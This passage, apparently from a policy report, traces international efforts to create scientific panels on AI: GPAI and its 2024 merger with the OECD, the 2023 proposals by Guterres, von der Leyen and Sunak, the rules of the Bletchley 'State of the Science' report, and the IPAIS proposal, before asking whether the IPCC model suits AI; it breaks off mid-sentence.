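In the same essay, Wyckoff blames GPAI's troubles on its structure, budget and mission. He is not a neutral judge, because GPAI and the OECD worked on the same subject and he had been a director at the OECD. In that role he oversaw the creation of its working party on AI, according to Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff*. He praises the OECD's record in contrast to GPAI's and advises the UN to reuse an existing body instead of building a new one. His account of GPAI still deserves attention because it is specific and other documents support parts of it.

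Brookings argues that Canada and France really wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. Their two centres oversaw the working groups and brought them together as an expert group, which was supposed to act like an IPCC for AI. Other members had no clear way to contribute and saw the founders as being in control. The founding statement gave the centres the more modest role of "support", but people who staff a project usually have a lot of influence over it, and at the start only Canada and France had centres.

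The imbalance later shrank, which the essay does not mention. Japan gained a centre in Tokyo, run by its communications research institute, NICT. By June 2024, India, Japan, Serbia, the United Kingdom and the United States held the government seats on the steering committee, and neither founder had one.

GPAI's budget suffered from the same arrangement. A government will rarely pay for another government's research centre. It can more easily pay an international organisation, but GPAI's founders had attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. They were slow to see how much money the secretariat would need. Brookings reports that uncertainty about funding led to frequent staff turnover and made GPAI lose its early momentum. The Montreal centre had been promised C$15 million before GPAI existed. This difference in funding between the shared secretariat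 and a national centre must have made it harder for the other members to feel that the work was theirs.

From this experience Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, or $25 million to $35 million in all. The essay does not break the figure down, so it is an experienced official's judgement rather than a costing. It also assumes a body of GPAI's general kind, and a panel with hundreds of authors and long rounds of government review could easily need more. Governments would have to take the money from something else, or accept it from technology companies or rich countries that might attach conditions.

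GPAI's fees suggest how far short it fell. By 2024, the annual contribution to the secretariat was €54,000. Even if all 29 members had paid it, the secretariat would have received less than €1.6 million a year, although the centres had separate funding.

Brookings considers GPAI's disputed mission its most basic problem. Experts joined believing that they would recommend policy and take part in international policymaking. France had encouraged this belief at Biarritz by asserting that the body would propose guidelines for AI over the long term. Governments instead wanted the experts to provide practical tools for carrying out policies that officials had made, an approach they summed up as "from policy to practice". Outsiders were also confused. In May 2020 the Associated Press reported that the United States had joined a panel "for setting ethical guidelines", although Kratsios ruled out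 setting standards in the same article.

According to Brookings, GPAI's experts grew frustrated and produced little that governments could use. Meanwhile the OECD and its own expert network defined AI, developed a scheme for classifying AI systems, and worked on tracking incidents in which AI causes harm. The lack of assessments probably hurt GPAI somewhat, because reviewing the evidence would have given its experts a recognisable job that was neither making policy nor building tools, and that the OECD was not already doing.

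### The merger with the OECD

A dispute over hosting forced members to act. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that ran until December 2023. According to GPAI (2024), the concept note for the merger, members spent 2023 trying to negotiate a replacement and failed. They extended the old agreement by six months and set up a working group of 18 members, which met five times between January and May 2024.

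The working group came up with two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could combine with the OECD's AI programme and keep its name. The executive council chose the combination on 7 March. Drafting continued until 26 June, when the council sent ministers the final text and gave them two days to comment, counting silence as consent. The hosting arrangement was due to expire on 30 June. GPAI and the OECD announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July, with 44 member countries, as the OECD (2024) reported.

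The note supports some of the complaints about control and money. Members asked for a structure whose operations would serve them and for "equal footing" in every decision, which suggests they were unhappy with their say in GPAI. The secretariat justified merging with the OECD as a way to cut costs and avoid two overlapping offices, but it already worked inside the OECD and could be expected to favor the merger.

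The merger changed most of the choices that a panel's designers have to make:

| Design choice | GPAI at its launch, 2020 | GPAI since the merger, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Open in the founding statement | Member governments nominate; the secretariat can invite others |
| Who sets the questions | Founders, through four themes | A plenary of governments, through a work programme |
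| Who approves the text | Open in the founding statement | The plenary, by consensus |
| Scope | Research and practical projects | Policy analysis, data and tools, and practical projects |
| Frequency | One experts' plenary a year | Two government plenaries a year; no fixed cycle of reports |
| Access to company information | No special access; industry experts take part | No special access; business observers and experts take part |
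| Money | National funding for the centres; contributions for the secretariat | The OECD's core budget, fees, voluntary gifts; national funding for the centres |

Members outside the OECD would pay an annual fee of €20,000. Brookings counts six such countries at the time of the merger, so their fees would have totaled only €120,000 a year. The OECD's members therefore pay for almost everything. This arrangement gave GPAI stable funding, but its budget is now part of the OECD's, and GPAI's members cannot set it by themselves.

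The new procedure for reports is closer to the IPCC's in one respect, the role of governments. GPAI's plenary now consists of governments, whereas IPAI's would have gathered experts. Governments comment on a report's outline and must approve the finished text before it can carry the GPAI and OECD logos.

Scientists write the IPCC's reports, whereas OECD officials write GPAI's. The GPAI secretariat drafts the outline with experts, takes it to the steering group and the plenary, and then writes the full document in consultation with the experts. This suits an organisation that produces policy analysis for its members, but it gives outside readers less reason to treat the result as the independent judgement of scientists.

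Experts can work outside the official programme on projects that the plenary has not approved. The note provides for a separate "affiliated" brand, with its own logo, for these projects. Members get three weeks to comment on each proposal, and the common budget does not pay for the projects. An expert group could in principle use this route to publish an assessment that governments had not negotiated, if it found other funding.

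### GPAI in 2026

GPAI now has 46 member countries and the European Union, more than 500 experts, and centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The United States is still a member, although it later opposed a UN panel on AI. China is not a member, and Senegal is the only African member.

Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Saudi Arabia's entry shows how far GPAI has moved from the group of democracies that Kratsios described in 2020. As an absolute monarchy, it would have found it harder to sign the draft Declaration of 2019, which included a commitment to democratic values, processes and institutions. Applicants must accept the OECD's Recommendation, show that they promote responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. In practice, the existing members decide by consensus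 what these conditions mean.

GPAI's members are much happier with its record than Brookings was. Ministers who met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 praised it for connecting research with policy and bringing technical developments to policymakers' attention, according to GPAI (2026). They saw new countries' interest as a sign of its growing influence. The ministers were praising their own organisation, however, and their summary gives no example of a policy that GPAI's work had changed. Growth is evidence that governments find membership worthwhile, but membership costs only €20,000 a year, so even a small benefit could justify joining.

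The work that the ministers discussed is mostly practical:

- a database that tracks governments' AI policies, which GPAI plans to supplement with live data on computing capacity and investment;
- a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI;
- a framework for voluntary reporting under the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima process;
- a policy toolkit, which GPAI is developing with countries and organisations outside its membership as well as inside it;
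- studies of AI in agriculture and of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

The three centres run pilot projects, competitions and discussions with young people.

Several of these products could help an official who has to write an AI strategy. It is hard to tell how many exist because of GPAI, since the OECD was already assembling a toolkit for trustworthy AI before the merger and now staffs the whole programme. The study of AI agents is probably the closest to what Canada and France first described, because it describes for governments what a new technology can do and where it is heading. But it covers only one subject, and the ministers did not ask for a regular review of the science of AI as a whole.

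## What did political leaders ask for in 2023, and what did they get?

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister each backed a new international body on AI and named the IPCC as a model. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England that November, governments agreed to support a report reviewing the science of advanced AI. The UK commissioned the report, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. Governments nominated experts to advise him but did not create a standing body.

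The calls came within a year of the release of ChatGPT. GPAI had been running for three years by then, but none of the three leaders proposed using it as the scientific panel. Governments valued it for other work, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists it among organisations commended for "applied research and practical activities".

### What the speeches asked for

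On 18 July, at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, António Guterres welcomed calls from "some Member States", which he did not name, for a new UN entity (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). He offered three models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for aviation; and the IPCC, which assesses research. A government could therefore support his proposal without knowing which kind of body it would get.

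The tasks he listed went well beyond assessment. The entity would help countries benefit from AI and reduce its risks, and would "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", which the IPCC does not do. The entity would have resembled the IPCC mainly in gathering expertise for governments, which he thought had a "huge skills gap" on AI. He wanted the private sector, civil society and independent scientists involved in governing AI, but he did not specify who would sit on the new body, who would nominate them or whether they would write reports. He left such questions to an advisory board that he convened as a first step. It began work in October as the Advisory Body.

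Ursula von der Leyen came closer to describing a scientific assessment. In her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September, she praised the IPCC as a panel that "provides the latest science to policymakers". She called for a similar body on AI's risks and benefits, with scientists, technology companies and independent experts "all around the table" (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). The Peninsula quoted her as saying "Yes, with scientists, but also tech companies", which suggests she wanted to stress the companies' presence.

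Von der Leyen's proposal borrowed the IPCC's function but not its membership. She did not mention governments as members or explain who would choose the experts or approve their findings. Like the 2019 drafts for the Franco-Canadian panel, her proposal would have given companies a role in a body that had to judge their products. She also hoped the body would enable a "fast and globally coordinated response", although the IPCC takes years to produce each round of reports.

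Rishi Sunak made the most specific proposal. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, described an earlier version of it from draft documents that British officials had sent to the summit's guests. The UK wanted an international group of academics to review existing research on AI safety in an annual "state of the science" report. Each country at the summit would nominate its own experts.

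On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak presented the idea publicly in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said that governments should "take inspiration" from the IPCC, which he described as a means of reaching international scientific consensus. He proposed "a truly global expert panel", nominated by "the countries and organisations attending", to publish a report on the state of AI science. The proposal no longer specified that the report would be annual. Taken literally, its wording would have allowed the AI companies and civil society groups attending to nominate experts too, although Sunak discussed companies separately, as partners that had given the UK privileged access to their models.

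He did not mention government approval, a budget or a permanent organisation. Like von der Leyen, he cited the IPCC more for its shared account of the evidence than for the procedure by which governments arrive at one. The following day, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues published principles for a safety-only panel in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023).

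### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

In his closing speech on 2 November, Sunak announced that "the whole international community" had agreed to his panel. He added that every country had committed to nominate experts and that Bengio would chair the "inaugural" report, which implied that more reports would follow (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*).

The official text, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), was more modest. It lists 29 countries and the European Union, far fewer than the IPCC's membership, but including China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and the United States. They agreed "to support the development" of a report, with the UK providing the secretariat. Only one report was certain, and it was due before the next summit.

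The panel's job had also changed. In the October draft, the nominees would have compiled the report, and in Sunak's first speech they would have published it. Under the November statement, Bengio and a group of leading academics would produce it, and representatives of the countries would form an Expert Advisory Panel. The statement does not explain this change, which happened in about a week.

Even the organisers may not have settled who would write the report. On 8 November, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, compared the arrangement to the IPCC, with some hesitation, and told MPs that a secretariat would "physically type the report" while the panel supplied the expertise (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The IPCC does not work that way, and the rules the UK published three months later gave the drafting to a separate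 group of experts. Observers could easily mistake the result for the panel Sunak had proposed. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) welcomed "an international panel of scientists" under Bengio.

The report's scope was narrower than what von der Leyen or Guterres had proposed. It would cover the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, but had no mandate to assess its benefits. Like the IPCC's reports, it would not recommend policies. It would inform the UN's Advisory Body and complement the work of the OECD and GPAI.

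In a separate session at the summit, nine developers agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. The agreement was voluntary, and Clifford acknowledged that a company could walk away from it "tomorrow". A new AI Safety Institute would do the testing in the UK. Sunak promised to share the institute's work with the world, but Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with Clifford, told the committee that the most sensitive national security tests could not be fully public. The governments gave Bengio's writers no right to see the results, so the report would depend on what companies and testers chose to publish.

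### What the nominees could and could not do

The UK government published the rules on 1 February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give the Chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version". The panel must meet at least twice while each report is being prepared, with the Chair presiding. Its members advise him and comment on drafts, and the secretariat collects their comments and coordinates the edits.

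Suppose a nominee thinks a draft exaggerates how much AI could help someone build a biological weapon. The nominee can object in a meeting, and the Chair and secretariat must then seek consensus within the panel. If they fail, the Chair decides. The panel next receives a near-final version, and a nominee who still disagrees can have the objection noted in a footnote or appendix, but cannot remove the passage or delay publication.

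An IPCC delegation can delay or weaken a sentence during line-by-line approval. Under the Bletchley rules, it could only have obtained a footnote, although a footnote from a large country could still embarrass the writers. These rules protected the text from political bargaining and made a deadline of a few months realistic. But no government had endorsed the findings, so any of them could later dismiss the report as the work of Bengio and his colleagues.

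The nominees also could not choose the Chair or commission another report. The UK had appointed Bengio as Chair, ran the secretariat and owned the copyright in the first report. This gave the host more influence than any other country, though the rules let the Chair overrule both the secretariat and the panel. The rules also required the report to disclose contributors' interests and describe expert disagreement objectively. Writers could use high-quality work that had not been peer reviewed, which was sensible because AI research moves faster than journals can publish it.

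Clifford had told MPs that the UK wanted nominees from outside government, mostly academics, without "big commercial interests". The rules set no such condition and left the choice to each country. According to Counter Terror Business' *International AI expert panel unveiled*, the first panel included Sony's chief technology officer, nominated by Japan, and the UN's technology envoy. A later list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* gives Canada's chief science adviser as that country's nominee. Officials and executives could bring useful knowledge, and they had less power to slant the text than they would have had as authors. But their presence makes it harder to describe the panel as a group of independent academics.

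The speeches and the final arrangement compare as follows.

| Design choice | Guterres, July 2023 | Von der Leyen, September 2023 | Sunak, 26 October 2023 | Rules of February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Open | Open | Countries and organisations at the summit | The Chair picks the writers; countries, the EU and the UN nominate advisers |
| Who sets the questions | Open | Open | Open | The Chair, within the agreed subject |
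| Who approves the text | Open | Open | Open | The Chair |
| Scope | Benefits, risks, monitoring and governance | Risks and benefits | The state of AI science, especially risks | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI |
| Frequency | Open | Open | Open; annual in the earlier draft | Two versions of one report in 2024; later reports undecided |
| Access to company information | Open; private sector involved | Open; companies take part | Open; companies give the UK separate access to models | No special access |
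| Money | Open | Open | Open | The UK provides the secretariat; no shared budget |

The main way Sunak's proposal was weakened was that the nominees no longer wrote the report. Von der Leyen and Guterres had asked for a body and did not get one, although Clifford told the committee that von der Leyen had welcomed the report as in line with what she had called for.

The full report came out on 29 January 2025. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) credits it to Bengio and 96 experts "nominated by 30 countries, the UN, EU, and OECD". This blurs the difference between writers and advisers, since under the rules governments nominated only the advisory panel. The arrangement outlasted its original mandate. In July 2025 the UK still kept a list of panel members, who were now expected to promote the findings in their own countries, and the OECD had gained a seat.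 Pouget, Dennis and colleagues judge in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* that the report achieved a great deal in a short time but suffered from a narrow scope, few stakeholders and a short initial mandate.

### Why a report and not an institution?

Speed is the best-documented reason. Clifford told MPs that the UK had been reluctant to rely on the UN's advisory body for the next summit because "these things traditionally take a long time". The organisers had pushed for a second summit after six months instead of a year, partly so that the report would not be out of date when it appeared. They expected much more powerful models in the summer of 2024 and wanted a synthesis before then. They chose Bengio partly because he was willing to meet that deadline.

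A ministry can commission a report and staff a small secretariat within weeks, but a new organisation needs agreement on its members, voting rules and budget, which is likely to take longer as more countries take part. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), including more participants wins political support but reduces speed and clarity of purpose.

Urgency explains why governments did not set up an institution before commissioning the first report, but they could have opened talks on a permanent panel at the same meeting. In its October draft, the UK had envisaged a report every year, which would have required some lasting arrangement.

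There is also good evidence that the UK wanted a form of cooperation that both the United States and China could join. Sunak argued in October that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. On the summit's second day, he chaired the session on testing models, which was for "like-minded" countries and did not include China. Ministers from all the countries, including China, met separately, and the report was the main result of their meeting. Clifford said that using experts from outside government would let all the countries, 28 by his count, "participate in an equal way". He called the report a "track 2" process, a diplomatic term for talks between people who do not formally represent their governments.

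This helps explain why the advisers were experts and why the report made no policy recommendations. It explains less well why no institution was created. Both countries belonged to the IPCC in 2023, so neither rejected intergovernmental panels on principle. The United States had resisted the Franco-Canadian panel and could plausibly have opposed another one, but that resistance came under a different administration, and Clifford did not testify that either country had such an objection.

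The evidence that governments were unwilling to create a new organisation is circumstantial. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) reports that critics had accused the summit itself of adding to an already crowded field, and names GPAI as the body the UK most needed to coordinate with. The summit's repeated promises to complement existing organisations fit that concern. In September, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) urged governments to set up a working group to design a global AI agency in time for the next summit, but they did not. That agency would have promoted and helped enforce safety standards, however, so governments might have rejected it and still accepted a scientific panel.

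The UK was willing to create its own organisation. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* lists a permanent AI Safety Institute among the summit's concrete results. Mian told the committee that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, and would keep that level of funding until the end of the decade. Any reluctance must therefore have concerned an international body, with shared control and costs. If a government objected to one at Bletchley, it probably did so in the negotiations, whose content Clifford declined to discuss with MPs.

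## What did the International Panel on AI Safety proposal of 2023 specify?

The International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) would have been a body of experts that regularly evaluated how capable AI was, how fast it was improving and what dangers it posed. Seven authors from industry and think tanks published its mission and seven design principles on 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit began. They did not settle who would run the panel, who would pay for it or how countries would join. Although the panel was compared with the IPCC, it would not have been intergovernmental, because governments had no formal role in it.

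### From newspaper article to proposal

Two of the seven, Suleyman and Schmidt (2023), had introduced the idea on 19 October in the Financial Times article *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. They argued that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of AI and should not rush to regulate it before gaining one. They said a panel should be able to tell lawmakers which models exist, what those models can do, what risks they carry, who is using them and where, and what they might look like in three years.

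The panel would gather existing science, as the IPCC does, but would not do primary research or propose policies. Suleyman and Schmidt thought this would keep it free of conflicts of interest and make it "cheap to run". Computer scientists and researchers would lead it, "rather than political appointees or diplomats". Companies would report to it even before any law required them to, because a trusted body would create the expectation that they do so. If a company withheld information, the panel would rely on public sources.

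Some of their questions would have been hard to answer from published research, which describes what many models can do but rarely records which companies and ministries have deployed them. To find out, a panel would have had to collect the data itself or persuade developers to hand it over.

Eight days later, the Carnegie Endowment published the fuller proposal by Suleyman and colleagues. Its seven authors then held or had held these posts:

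- Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind and chief executive of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer;
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of California's supreme court;
- Ian Bremmer, president of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, who had just joined the UN's Advisory Body;
- Jason Matheny, president of RAND, a research organisation that works largely for the US government;
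- Philip Zelikow, a historian who had directed the staff of the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001;
- Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had chaired the US National Security Commission on AI;
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

All of them worked mainly in the United States, a narrow base for a body that needed the trust of governments worldwide.

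The title describes the text as a summary, but a fuller version does not seem to have appeared, nor do any further signatories. Carnegie takes no institutional positions, so publishing the text was not an endorsement. The nearest thing to outside support from the industry came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said that oversight could start with a body similar to the IPCC, as Milmo reported in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (2023). Hassabis was backing the general idea, since he spoke two days before the seven published their proposal.

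### The seven principles in practice

The first principle, "global engagement", called for experts from around the world, so that companies and "responsible governments" would trust the results. The word "responsible" suggests the seven did not expect to convince every government. To apply the principle, someone would have had to write nomination rules, pay for experts from poorer countries and decide whether to recruit in China, which the seven did not mention.

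The panel was also to be "science-led and expert-driven", free of commercial bias but drawing on knowledge from companies, universities, governments and civil society. The people who know most about the newest models usually work for the companies that sell them. The panel could have let these people write its reports if they declared their interests, or limited them to reviewing. The proposal has no rule on conflicts of interest, which the panel would have needed in either case.

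"Focused" meant that the panel would deal with safety and security and leave everything else to other forums. The proposal did not define safety, so the panel's leaders would have decided borderline cases, such as a medical chatbot that gives worse advice in some languages than in others.

Despite its name, the "Impartial" principle concerned trade secrets. The panel would "respect and protect corporate intellectual property" so that all the major developers felt comfortable sharing detailed information. This would have required confidentiality agreements, secure storage and a procedure for deciding which findings the panel could publish without revealing how a model worked.

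To minimise "entanglement with politics", the panel would have no power to regulate or make policy, but it would need to earn enough respect to influence national decisions. IPAIS would publish its findings without knowing whether any government would respond, whereas the IPCC reports to its own member governments.

Under the sixth principle, the panel would improve existing ways of gathering information and advance new, internationally recognised benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. This would have required engineers, computing power and access to the models. The panel would also have had to replace tests that became too easy for models or whose answers developers had used in training.

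Finally, "independent" meant having stable funding that allowed "complete analytic independence". The money could have come from an endowment, or from multi-year commitments by many funders, so that the panel could survive the loss of any one of them.

### More than a review of the literature

The panel's core mission was to regularly evaluate the state of AI and its risks. Suleyman and colleagues added three tasks that went beyond an ordinary scientific assessment.

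The panel was to estimate when AI would reach technological milestones. These dates depend partly on how much companies invest and what they choose to build, so the panel could not have taken them directly from published experiments. It would probably have had to collect expert judgements and report how far they differed. The panel was also to follow technical and policy solutions to the risks, which would have come close to policy advice unless it only compared the options.

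The third and largest addition concerned metrics. The panel would use commonly agreed ones where it could, and where none existed "it would help produce them". Designing a test and running it on a new model creates new evidence. Eight days earlier, Suleyman and Schmidt had promised a body that did no primary research, which they said would keep it cheap and free of conflicts. A panel that builds a test and then reports the scores is partly assessing its own work, and a developer with a bad score can blame the test.

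There were good reasons to take that risk. If nobody has measured what governments are asking about, a panel limited to existing measurements can only say so. The word "help" could also mean that the panel would just identify gaps and other organisations would fill them. The seven expected a network of government safety institutes, which did not yet exist, to do research directly. They also mentioned the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic had co-founded that summer.

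They described the panel as a purely fact-finding exercise "initially", without explaining what it might become.

### What the proposal left open

The 2023 proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety listed several problems for further discussion: long-term funding, broad international support, a suitable governance structure and ways to protect the panel's credibility. It therefore left open most of the choices that determine how a panel works.

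| Design choice | Article, 19 October 2023 | Proposal, 27 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Open | Open |
| Who sets the questions | Open | Open |
| Who approves the text | Open | Open |
| Scope | Capabilities, risks, impacts and timelines | The same, with a focus on safety and security |
| Frequency | "Regularly" | "Regularly" |
| Access to company information | Voluntary reports; public information as a fallback | Voluntary sharing, with protection for intellectual property |
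| Money | Open; "cheap to run" | A stable base; source open |

The promised low cost looks doubtful because the panel would have had to develop benchmarks, adding laboratory work to the ordinary costs of an international body.

Both texts refer to an international membership, but neither specifies whether the members would be people, institutes or states. Governments might have offered money or suggested names, but the proposal gave them no vote on the panel's chair, questions or findings. They could therefore have ignored the result, as they did with the Global Biodiversity Assessment.

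The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper published five months after the proposal, identified the choice that the seven had avoided, whether to involve companies and civil society in an AI panel as authors or as overseers. Many people wanted them involved, but few had specified the role. According to the paper, company experts might need a large share of the authorship, but governments might want to keep ultimate oversight if the findings were to inform regulation. Cuéllar had commented on a draft.

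### Company leaders and the choice of scope

Two of the seven ran companies that the panel would have assessed, and Schmidt had invested in both. Norman Lewis, a writer for the online magazine Spiked, attacked the idea on these grounds before the full proposal came out. In *AI hysteria is out of control*, Lewis (2023) argued that AI experts spread fear because it makes governments depend on them, and that rules such as licences for advanced AI would lock in the advantages of the existing tech giants. He wrote that a panel would move the debate into "the private corridors of Big Tech and government agencies".

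Lewis wrongly described the panel as a regulator, and his confidence that AI was "a million miles away" from acting on its own has proved misplaced. But the conflict of interest is real. Protection for trade secrets and the lack of any power to demand information both suited developers. In their defence, the seven did ask for independence from commercial bias, and no panel could understand the newest models without help from the people who build them. They also left governance open, so others could still have barred companies from choosing the authors. But the proposal needed to include that rule itself, rather than only a principle of independence.

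*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop report, warned that leading developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to understate the risks of their systems, and that a panel must be protected from this pressure without losing the legitimacy that comes from broad participation. Lewis, by contrast, feared exaggeration. A company could plausibly do both, by exaggerating the distant dangers of AI in general while playing down the present faults of its own product.

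Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Global AI governance* that large technology companies were drawing attention away from the harms their products already caused and towards speculative ones, and that this had shaped the Bletchley summit. They also cited a 2020 article by Schmidt as an example of industry figures using talk of an arms race to seek more funding and less regulation.

A panel limited to safety and security would have left out much of what worried some critics, including biased decisions and lost jobs. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told a House of Lords committee that many of the safety risks under study were "hypothetical" and mattered less than regulating facial recognition, according to GRIP's *Global debate on AI regulation gathers pace with call for international panel*. Her point applies to IPAIS, although she was talking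 about AI safety in general.

The seven anticipated objections to the narrow scope, arguing that safety and security were the most urgent problem and that other forums could cover the rest. A narrow scope does make a report faster to write and easier to keep coherent, a trade-off that the Carnegie Endowment also acknowledged in August 2024. But those other forums would have had to exist and attract similar attention, and the proposal did nothing to bring that about. A broad scope doesn't guarantee coverage either. The UN Panel has a much wider remit, but Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* complains that the panel's report largely omits harms that the journalist Maria Ressa has documented.

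### Secrets without the power to compel

IPAIS would have offered companies confidentiality because it could not force them to disclose anything. If the panel had concluded from confidential tests that a model could help someone make a weapon, outside scientists could not have checked the evidence. But the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that if the panel had used only peer-reviewed work, as scientific rigour would suggest, it would have missed the latest information that companies hold.

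The 2024 Carnegie Endowment working paper put more weight on openness. It proposed that a scientific body negotiate standing arrangements with developers for access to their latest models, and serve as a clearinghouse, or public register, for news of advanced civilian AI research. It cited the Biosafety Clearing-House, through which countries share information on genetically modified organisms. A register would help most with facts that companies are willing to publish, whereas IPAIS was meant to obtain facts they are unwilling to publish.

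Another possibility is for a body separate from the scientific panel to collect information from companies. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted a trusted third party, outside both government and industry, to do this. Their model was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which arose because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. Such a body could pass on general lessons so that the panel could work in the open, but the panel would have to trust summaries of evidence it had not seen.

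None of this solves the problem of a company that refuses to take part. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that expectations would grow into a norm. That is plausible for routine facts about a model, but less so for a test result that could delay a launch, because the company that disclosed it would be embarrassed while its silent rivals kept selling. The seven could answer that a body with legal powers would have needed a treaty or national laws, which would have taken years. They could also say that the panel could at least have named the companies that refused, though they did not include that threat in the proposal.

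### Consensus, China and the market

Schmidt repeated his call at a forum in Washington later in 2023, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked it in *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*. James Broughel, a senior fellow at the institute, called an IPCC for AI "a historic mistake" and argued that official statements from such bodies encourage groupthink and marginalise sceptical scientists. This was a fair worry about IPAIS, which was meant to advance a scientific consensus. The proposal did not require the panel to report disagreement, though the UK later wrote such a requirement for the Bletchley report.

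His colleague Jessica Melugin, writing for Fox News, objected that the IPCC lets political representatives shape its final reports, which IPAIS would have avoided. She also argued that China and the European Union would favour their own firms if they had seats on the panel. The proposal offered seats to experts, not states, but her concern was reasonable because an expert from any country can come under pressure at home.

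Melugin also thought that no small group could understand knowledge scattered among so many engineers, users and entrepreneurs, and that markets handle it better. This is an argument against central planning, which IPAIS would not have done. It counts somewhat against the panel's forecasts of technological milestones, but little against a review of test results, which buyers and investors could use as easily as regulators.

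### What became of it

IPAIS was never founded. Within a week of the proposal's publication, the governments at Bletchley Park had backed Bengio's report, which, like the proposal, put scientists in charge, focused narrowly on advanced AI, and excluded policy recommendations. These similarities do not show that the proposal influenced the report, since von der Leyen had already called for an expert panel and British officials had been circulating their own plan.

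Bengio's report also differed from the IPAIS proposal. Governments had a formal role in the report, through their advisers. It was to summarise existing research "rather than producing new material", in the words of the UK government. Its secretariat sat mainly in the UK's AI Safety Institute, with some staff at Mila. Governments took on the testing that IPAIS might have done.

Companies did take part in the process as reviewers. The first full report, which the UK government published in January 2025, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu among its reviewers, along with Carnegie and RAND. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds OpenAI to the list but omits Zhipu. As reviewers, companies can point out errors but have no say in the conclusions, a more limited role than the proposal might have allowed. The later UN Panel also resembled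 IPAIS in having individual experts as members.

The Carnegie Endowment working paper of March 2024 stated that a permanent scientific body would most likely grow out of the Bletchley report. In August, a second Carnegie Endowment publication urged the UN to produce regular reports with "deep involvement from member states", which the proposal by Carnegie's president had not included.

By the end of that year, four of the seven had moved on to a different kind of project. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), written with Schmidt and Matheny, called on the United States and its partners to prepare for hostile uses of AI. According to the Hoover Institution, which published the report, it proposed three circles of cooperation: a core coalition for defence, the countries and companies that produce AI, and everyone else worried about the risks. It also called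 for governments to have their own capacity to evaluate dangerous models. A neutral panel could still have served the outermost circle, but the four now gave priority to a defence led by the United States.

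## Does the climate panel's model suit AI?

The IPCC's model only partly suits AI. Governments would benefit from a regular, shared account of the evidence on AI, as they do on climate change, but no panel could produce one every year by following the IPCC's procedure. The Advisory Body took a similar view in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It named the IPCC, IPBES, the UN's radiation committee and a committee on Antarctic research as precedents, but found none of them "perfectly suited to assessing AI technology". It advised against copying any of them directly but didn't explain where each falls short.

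Other critics have raised more specific objections, most of which are reasons to change a panel's design rather than reasons not to have one. The hardest to answer is that companies own much of the evidence, because a panel cannot solve that by changing its own rules.

### Models change faster than reports

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised the IPCC model six weeks after the General Assembly created the UN Panel. In *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), it argued that representative, consensus-based bodies are "ill-suited to keep up with rapidly-changing technologies" and may cope no better with a sudden crisis. Jessica Melugin wrote on Fox News that expert panels modelled on the IPCC "are no answer".

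Release dates give a rough idea of the problem. OpenAI released the first five numbered generations of its GPT models in June 2018, February 2019, June 2020, March 2023 and August 2025, or one roughly every 22 months. The numbering hides some large advances. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the company also released GPT-4o in May 2024 and two models that reason at length before answering, o1 in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025. If those count, a major release came about every seven months. At these rates, a panel would see the following number of new models in one cycle:

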